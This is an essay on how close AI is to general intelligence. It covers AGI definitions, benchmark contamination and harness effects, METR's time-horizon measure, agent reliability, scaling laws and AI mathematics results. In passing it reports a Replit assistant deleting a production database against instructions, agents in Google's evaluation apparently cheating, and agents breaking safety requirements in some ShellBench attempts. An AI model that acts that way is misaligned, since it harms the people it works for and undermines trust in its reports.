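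The example of self-driving cars supports Irving's argument. In 2005 nobody argued about whether a taxi with remote helpers counted as driverless, because no such taxi existed. Now that such taxis exist, Rodney Brooks and Waymo's passengers could disagree about it. The example also answers the essay in Huxiu, since the dispute has continued with the taxis already on the road.

But disagreement is evidence that AGI is near only if people would disagree less when AGI was far away. People disagreed about the definition long before large language models, and Legg and Hutter had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence by 2007. More recently, serious people have begun to disagree about whether a particular system qualifies, which is better evidence. Even so, travelers to New York have a map, and nobody has one for AGI. Waymo met the loosest definition of "driverless" years ago,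 but no car has yet met the strictest. An AI system might likewise meet the loosest definition of AGI decades before one meets the strictest.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful when AI was far from meeting any of the definitions, because they all lay in roughly the same direction. It would have stayed useful if AI had improved evenly, from a child's level to an expert's, because a system would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. Toner thinks today's systems already meet some definitions but fall well short of others, and that the term now mostly causes misunderstanding.

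Vague terms can be useful even when the event they describe is near. "Recession" is vague, and the committee of economists that dates American recessions often does so long afterward. In December 2008, it announced that one had begun a year earlier. People still forecast recessions and prepare for them. But when governments need a rule, they tend to use a numerical threshold. American states extend unemployment benefits when the measured unemployment rate passes a set level, without waiting for the committee to declare a recession.

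The same approach works for AI. Toner suggests that anyone who expects a sudden change should name the development that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Hendrycks and colleagues have a similar list, which includes AI that could design a pandemic pathogen and AI that could attack power grids. Their "Replacement AI", which would do almost every task better and more cheaply than people, is the most relevant to anyone worried about jobs. Each of these calls for different preparations, and a government could need some of them long before others. Lawmakers also mostly avoid the word "AGI".

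OpenAI's release of Astra shows the difference. Business Standard reports that OpenAI judged Astra the first model to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. OpenAI responded by restricting the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. It made no comparable change to the release in response to Brockman's remarks about the AGI era.

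Lists of specific capabilities are limited too, because they contain only what somebody thought of. Brooks's 2018 predictions didn't include a chatbot that writes essays, fixes code and passes law exams. Developers didn't plan each of those abilities separately, and several appeared in the same model. The term "AGI" is at least a useful reminder that one system may acquire many abilities at once, including some that nobody listed. Planners therefore have reason to keep some preparations general, such as testing new models for abilities their developers didn't intend, but the term doesn't help them predict when such a system will arrive.

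## Do tests overstate what AI systems can do?

Test scores usually overstate how well an AI system will do ordinary work, mainly because the tasks that are easiest to grade are the ones AI systems do best. But some flaws in tests lower scores, and flaws can't explain how fast scores have risen.

### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model reads the bug report and edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the edit works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

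The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This is contamination, and it inflates scores, because a model can remember an answer it couldn't have worked out. OpenAI also examined 138 bugs that models often failed to fix. In at least 59.4% of them, the tests rejected correct solutions. (A test can do this by, say, requiring a function name that the bug report never mentioned.)

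That is about 82 bugs, or 16% of the set. If the faulty tests rejected every correct fix, a model that correctly fixed all 500 bugs would score about 84%. It could score higher only by guessing unstated details or remembering the original fix. So the benchmark understates the skill of a model that scores well below 84%, while further gains near the top may come more from memory than from skill. The research organization Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

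Other benchmarks have similar faults. In τ-bench, agents act as customer service staff who change bookings and issue refunds. A review found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) later compared results on all 50 with results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks. The agents' confidence was also better founded than it had seemed, because an agent that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

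### The software around the model

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came out on the same day in September. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context during long sessions.

Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things. The 62.7% score, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like figure, is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals. The 99.9% score is the better measure of what OpenAI's whole system can do, as long as the features help with long tasks in general and not just with these games. The harness doesn't explain most of the progress on the benchmark. The top score among leading models was 0.5% when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March, so even Astra's lower score was a gain of more than 60 points in under six months.

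Changing the harness can also change which model comes first. ShellBench, a November 2026 benchmark of everyday jobs involving email, calendars and receipts, draws on more than 10 million anonymized interactions with agents. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The model generally mattered more than the harness, but the harness mattered more for stronger models.

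### What a high score leaves out

A test can have sound questions and a fair harness and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers claim it measures. SWE-bench's automatic tests check that the program works, but a project's maintainers also care whether new code is readable and fits with the rest. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reported in a March 2026 note that maintainers would not accept many of the changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

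Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two of the six had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. One small employer's standard isn't a general measure, and a model that falls short of an employee may still be worth using if it costs much less. But people usually have a comparison with an employee in mind when they read that a model has reached human level.

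A combined index also hides differences between fields. In September Astra led the index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, as Epoch's Jaeho Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows how a model can score well and still frustrate its users. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. User reports are weak evidence, since annoyed customers post more than satisfied ones. Still, a benchmark question states exactly what the model should do, so benchmarks would probably miss a model's trouble working out what users want.

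Benchmark designers need to grade thousands of answers cheaply, so they choose tasks that a computer can check. AI developers need such tasks too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success, which works best when software can recognize success immediately. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this training has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Tasks that are easy to put in a benchmark are therefore also easy to train on, so a model's score on them will tend to be higher than its success at work in general, even if nobody cheats and every question is sound.

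### How METR's time horizon works

A percentage score on a benchmark is hard to relate to anything outside the benchmark. METR's answer is the time horizon, which Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR first assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times people with relevant experience as they do them. It then has each AI model attempt the same tasks and records how often the model succeeds. Success becomes less likely as the human time gets longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

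p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p(t) is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p(t) is 0.8.

The two horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the whole curve, which puts the 95% horizon at about two minutes. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and METR chose it for convenience. But it shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate required.

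A five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on a particular selection of tasks that take a person five hours. The model itself may take more or less time, and its success rate may be different on other five-hour tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | 40 minutes | |
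| GPT-5 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and the last from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The intervals in the last two rows overlap so much that the data can't establish which model is better.

The estimates became unreliable because METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. If a model completes most of those, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 50, and a single task can change the estimate a lot.

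In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied to claims that Mythos had "broken" the graph that METR had run out of hard enough tasks only at the 50% success level, and that plenty were still hard if the required success rate was 80% or 95%. He was right about the 80% level, where Mythos's horizon was about four hours and METR had many more tasks to measure it with. But the 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate to the 50% ones, so choosing the stricter level lowers the numbers without changing the trend much.

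The choice of tasks affects the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original set with a larger one, raising the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 and fixing or removing some tasks that were confusing or wrongly scored. The change cut the estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the horizon's implied growth from about 10-fold a year to about 17-fold.

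In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that METR's exercise is close to worthless. He objects that METR timed a small group of people, largely its own peers, and he quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: software grades every task, none involves working with or against other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few heavily penalize a mistake.

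These objections cast more doubt on the horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office than on the trend. METR judges every model against the same human times, so if those times were all double what they should be, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be an illusion only if the error grew with the length of the task, or if models were improving at METR's kind of task but not at others. The second is a serious possibility, and METR has since tested for it.

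### METR's November report

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new test set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

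METR's new set has longer tasks, but their human completion times are less certain. Timing a person for a week is expensive, so most of the human times in the set are estimates. If the estimators overestimate the times for long tasks more than for short ones, the new horizons will be too long and will appear to grow too fast.

The models did much worse on tasks whose answers a computer couldn't check. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that the models failed on them. METR had only a few judgment tasks, so its report is much better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is.

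### Capability and reliability

An agent can be capable of every step in a job and still usually fail at the job. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, the job has 100 steps, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and any mistake ruins the job, it completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the job about 90% of the time. Both sides can cite this arithmetic, because it explains why an agent that impresses people in a short demonstration can be useless for a long job, and how a small improvement per step can produce a sudden jump in the length of job an agent can finish. METR similarly found, in its 2025 post on the time horizon, that agents struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps.

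The calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent, but they often can be fixed. A programming agent can run its code, see an error message and try again. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes the 100-step job about 90% of the time.

Agents can correct a mistake only when something reveals it, which is one more reason they do well at programming. An agent that picks an unpromising research question gets no error message. Some mistakes can't be undone, as when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Mistakes can also share a cause. An agent that misunderstands the request at the start will get many later steps wrong, and running it again may not help.

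If an AI agent had a constant risk of an irreparable mistake per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Claude Opus 4.5 must have failed at many short tasks while completing some long ones, so something besides length makes tasks hard for it.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They borrowed four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes when conditions change slightly, whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. They turned these into 12 metrics and used them to assess 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models were tested on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general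 assistant, and each model attempted each task five times.

To measure consistency of outcome, they take the share of runs in which a model succeeds at a task, p, and average the following over all the tasks:

(2p − 1)²

The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails at the same fifth of its tasks and always succeeds at the rest scores 1. An agent with an 80% chance of success at every task has the same accuracy but scores only 0.36 over many runs.

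Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Newer models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely on average. But on GAIA they were no better than older models at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse.

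Models score poorly on consistency partly because of how the metric works. A model that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score of 1. A better model that succeeds half the time is more accurate, but its consistency score is 0. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary because they can solve a problem in more ways. They deliberately chose metrics that don't reward accuracy, and their finding that models are inconsistent stands. But someone choosing an agent should look at accuracy and reliability together.

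The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and doesn't include GPT-6 Astra. ShellBench includes Astra, and researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. Astra had the best score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Across all models, about 10% of attempts that got a generally correct result still broke at least one safety requirement.

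How much this matters depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted coding assistants, despite their mistakes, because a person reviews the code. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a good assistant, but it should not issue refunds unsupervised.

### What happens on real work

OpenAI has published figures on how its own researchers use agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The rate varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

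In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the author and investor Ramez Naam compared these figures, and similar ones from Google, with what benchmarks would predict. At 80% success, he found a real-world horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. He estimated the horizon METR's tests would measure, using the rule that it doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates were 41 times the real-world figure at Google and 33 times at OpenAI. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

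Some of this gap comes from timing different kinds of programmers. METR's times are for skilled programmers who are new to the code, and a specialist in that code can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google's times are for specialists, the unexplained gap could be as small as a factor of three or four. Naam replies that the difference between programmers is too small to close the gap, which is true, but it could account for most of the gap.

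Naam also claims that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than forecast. This claim depends heavily on his choice to measure horizons at an 80% success rate. The results in the table below come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's success rates for two task-length bands, treating each band as its midpoint.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
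| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely changed. A curve through two points gives only rough estimates, especially at the 80% level, which lies well outside the data. But the pattern fits the reliability research, with agents completing longer and longer jobs some of the time but still often failing at short ones.

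Even at a 50% success rate, the task lengths differ widely: a working week on METR's tests is about 18 times the 2 hours 15 minutes implied by OpenAI's figures. OpenAI says its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

A weakness of company data is that nobody holds the tasks fixed. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff moved on to harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suit agents.

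METR tried to avoid this problem by using a real project whose results are easy to measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were just noise. Human contributors spend very roughly $2,500 of their time for each 1%, so even the best agents were worth the money only for small budgets. However, the agents started from a record that people had already optimized 78 times, which left few easy improvements.

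Other projects are too long and expensive to repeat hundreds of times. In April 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, with many coauthors, proposed "open-world evaluations" for these, in which researchers give an agent one long, messy real-world task and report in detail what happened. Google's operating system project was an evaluation of this kind. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues object that Google never defined what counted as human help. Google also mentioned an earlier run in which the agents appeared to cheat, but didn't say how many trial runs there were in total. They do credit Google for publishing the exact cost, which many such reports leave out. Open-world evaluations complement benchmarks, because a single run can prove that an agent is able to do something but can't show how often it would succeed.

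Peter Kirgis and colleagues applied the idea to research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, had a similar outcome.

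Narayanan and Kapoor titled their August essay on the study "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which is a strong conclusion to draw from two papers. The judges had also worked on the same questions, so they may have judged approaches unlike their own too harshly. Still, the agents failed at judgment and succeeded at engineering, as the models did on METR's November tasks.

### How tests can understate ability

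Most of the evidence so far favors the skeptics, but testers can also miss a model's abilities because of a weak harness, a short time limit or a badly worded instruction. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement programmers noticed during 2025 came from better harnesses rather than better models. A tester who had kept the old harness would have missed that part. A high score on fresh questions shows that a model can succeed under some conditions, but a model that scores low might still succeed under different ones.

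AI systems have also improved quickly on hard tests. Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected edition, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. That September, about 14 months after the launch, Astra solved all but one, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

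A skeptic can point out that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems. But a model that misses one problem in 43 can't have done much worse on the ones OpenAI hadn't seen. Corrections to the answer key don't explain the rise from 5% in 2025 either. Even if 42% of the original answers had been wrong, a model that could solve nearly everything would have scored above 50% that year.

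One would most expect such progress in mathematics, because an answer is either right or wrong. Skeptics would find it harder to defend the claim that models aren't improving at anything else. A year ago, METR graded every model "clearly below the bar" on its task of designing an evaluation. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar", though METR still wouldn't use what the model produced.

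## Will present methods stall before they reach general intelligence?

Making language models bigger probably won't produce general intelligence by itself, but developers no longer rely on size alone. They pretrain a model to predict text, then train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, and they let it run programs as it works. This combination shows no sign of stalling on tasks that researchers can score. It is less clear whether these methods can produce a system that learns a job over several months, as a new employee does.

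### Three arguments for a stall

Marcus argues that general intelligence requires abstraction, the ability to apply a rule to any case, however unfamiliar. A neural network, he says, learns statistical patterns from its training examples and is reliable only on cases that resemble them. More examples make more cases familiar, but they don't turn the patterns into rules. He concludes that larger networks won't be enough, and that AI also needs symbolic components, which handle explicit representations by fixed rules, as ordinary computer programs do.

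In 1998 Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Someone who had watched 1010 become 1010 would copy 1111 as 1111, but the network gave 1110, because the last digit had been 0 in every example. If Marcus is right that today's models share this weakness, they should make similar mistakes on unfamiliar versions of tasks they normally do well, and larger models should keep making them. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

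LeCun argues that a system can't plan in the physical world without a model of how that world responds to its actions, and that text contains too little of the information needed to build one. He concludes that a system trained mainly on text won't reach human-level intelligence, however large it is. To support the claim about text, he calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, at roughly two million bytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours. A large language model learns from a similar amount of text, which by his estimate would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

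Bytes are a crude measure of information, since most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before. People blind from birth also become as intelligent as anyone else. One of LeCun's predictions has failed too. He said in a 2022 interview that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but by the following year chatbots were correctly answering that it does. His claims about robots have held up better, since robots still can't cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

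The third argument is that language models lack two abilities general intelligence requires, learning continually and learning from few examples. A model's internal settings normally stop changing when the developer releases it, and it needs vastly more text than a person does. Making the model larger doesn't obviously fix either problem, so on this argument general intelligence will need new ideas. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a version of this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He complained that you can't just tell an agent something and expect it to remember, and guessed that solving such problems would take about a decade.

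In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, supplied the theory behind the complaint about data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a skill that took enormous amounts of practice to learn is weak evidence of intelligence. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while a leading model may train on 30 trillion fragments of words, roughly 300,000 times as many.

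An employer could test this argument by giving an agent the same job for six months and seeing whether it improves without retraining. Defenders of present methods reply that models already learn from examples within a conversation, that agents can keep notes, and that companies release better models every few months. AI systems' rapid gains on the ARC-AGI-3 games also suggest that they can learn some skills quickly. But learning a game in one session is much easier than accumulating years of experience in a job.

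The critics agree that language models aren't enough, but they disagree about what to add. R&D World reports that Marcus was delighted when Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, praised him for recognizing the limits of language models early. But Sutton wants systems that learn from their own experience, and has long argued against building human knowledge into them. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict the world from video and other sensory data. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus treats LeCun's decision to join a company working on reasoning and world models as a complete reversal, which is only partly fair because LeCun had advocated world models for years.

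### Why each gain costs more

The case for scaling rests on a regularity that researchers measured. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. N is the number of adjustable settings in the model, and D is the number of text fragments it trains on. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the excess loss, which scaling can reduce.

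Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D. If a developer divides extra computing power between N and D in the best way, the formula implies that the excess loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.154), where C is computing power. Ten times the computing power therefore removes only about 30% of the excess. Equal reductions become more and more expensive:

| Excess loss falls from | To | Computing power grows by a factor of |
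|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 91 |

The three steps together take about 8,300 times the original computing power. A later Epoch AI reanalysis found a somewhat better return, with the last step multiplying the required computing power by about 50. Under both estimates, improvement continues, but each step takes more computing power than the one before.

Marcus objects that scaling laws are empirical observations like Moore's law, which eventually ran out. He is right that nothing guarantees the pattern will hold at sizes nobody has tried. The formula also doesn't predict which abilities come with a given loss. A small improvement in prediction might turn a garbled proof into a valid one, or it might have no practical value. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI recently published figures on how its models' text prediction has improved over time and asked other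 companies to do the same. If they did, outsiders could check whether the returns are falling faster than the formula predicts.

Present methods depend on data, power and chips, which are all limited. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that the stock of usable public text was about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can reuse text a few times with little loss, or have models generate more. Generated data works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can discard wrong answers.

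In a separate study that year, Epoch looked at all the constraints and judged that a training run with about 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power would be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. A single site might draw one to five gigawatts, as much as one to five large nuclear reactors produce, and chipmakers would have to expand production of specialized memory and packaging. By Hoffmann's formula, a 10,000-fold increase would remove about three-quarters of the excess loss.

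Growth can't continue at that pace for long afterward. If computing power for the largest training runs kept growing fourfold each year, it would rise another million-fold in the following decade. No plausible budget could cover that without enormous improvements in hardware. Scaling will therefore probably slow in the 2030s at the latest, unless AI itself makes the economy much larger.

Progress could still continue, because developers also learn to use computing power more efficiently. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months since 2012, though with wide uncertainty. Gains at one stage of training can also help the next. Brockman told an interviewer that a model with better pretraining makes fewer mistakes when it later learns by trial and error.

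In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Infobae reports that 475 people responded. They chose to take part, and about two-thirds worked in universities, so they may not represent the field. They may also have interpreted the question differently, with some counting reinforcement learning and tools as current approaches and others thinking only of making models bigger. The result is good evidence that AI researchers weren't united behind the companies' optimism, but it doesn't settle what will happen, because expert panels have often underestimated AI progress.

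### Apple's puzzle test

Marcus's favorite evidence is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ordinary mathematics tests might have leaked into the training data, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise without changing the rules.

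In the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and ten take 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty puzzles. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds of model failed completely. The reasoning models also wrote less working as they approached that size, although they had room for more. When the researchers supplied the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

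Critics replied that the test itself caused some of the failures. A model could write at most 64,000 text fragments. If each move takes about ten, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 and can't fit. But a ten-disk solution needs about 10,000, so the limit doesn't explain why models failed there. Critics also objected to a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the researchers counted every attempt as a failure.

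Many people learned of these objections from a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, points out that an AI wrote much of the reply, and that it was meant as a joke and full of errors. But the reply is right that some of the crossing puzzles are impossible. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the tests in July 2025 without the impossible puzzles and found that models easily solved very large crossing puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

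Accuracy can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability, because small error rates compound over a long list of moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and practically none with ten disks. This doesn't explain why the models wrote out less reasoning on harder puzzles, though they may have stopped trying to list hundreds of moves.

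The Tower of Hanoi results support Marcus's claim that language models are unreliable at carrying out long procedures by themselves. They are weaker evidence that the models lack abstraction, because the same models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Someone who can write that program understands the rule, even if they would make a mistake in a thousand moves.

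Marcus also cites a 2026 Tufts University study of models that control robots. On a three-block version of the puzzle, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version it hadn't seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time, and the neural models never did. The hybrid's advantage is real, but a planner is much better suited to a puzzle with a few fixed rules than to work in a cluttered kitchen.

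### The record since 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising, which is evidence against a stall in present methods. It rose from about 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142 (OpenAI's o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and about 166 (Astra, September 2026). In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch analysis, with data to the end of 2025, found that scores had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

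The faster growth began around when companies introduced reasoning models, so it is poor evidence that scaling up pretraining alone works. The index also shares its benchmarks' bias toward tasks that are easy to grade. Within those limits, the index clearly contradicts the claim that present methods, including reinforcement learning, had already stalled.

Mathematics provided more dramatic evidence. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and in October it released hundreds of further results. (Counts vary: Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives 706, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof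 of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives 377.)

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

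Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the last. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, the kernel follows strict logical rules and works nothing like a language model, so Claude's work was checked independently.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. The statement of the hypothesis in Alpöge's code matched the existing, expert-vetted one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules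 out a hidden assumption.

A bug in Lean could in principle still let a false proof through, though the chance is very small. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had helped people find several such bugs earlier in the year. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), his checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof.

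The other results have had less scrutiny, or a different kind:

| Result | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false | May 2026 | Someone submitted a 1.2-million-line Lean proof, written with human help, in July |
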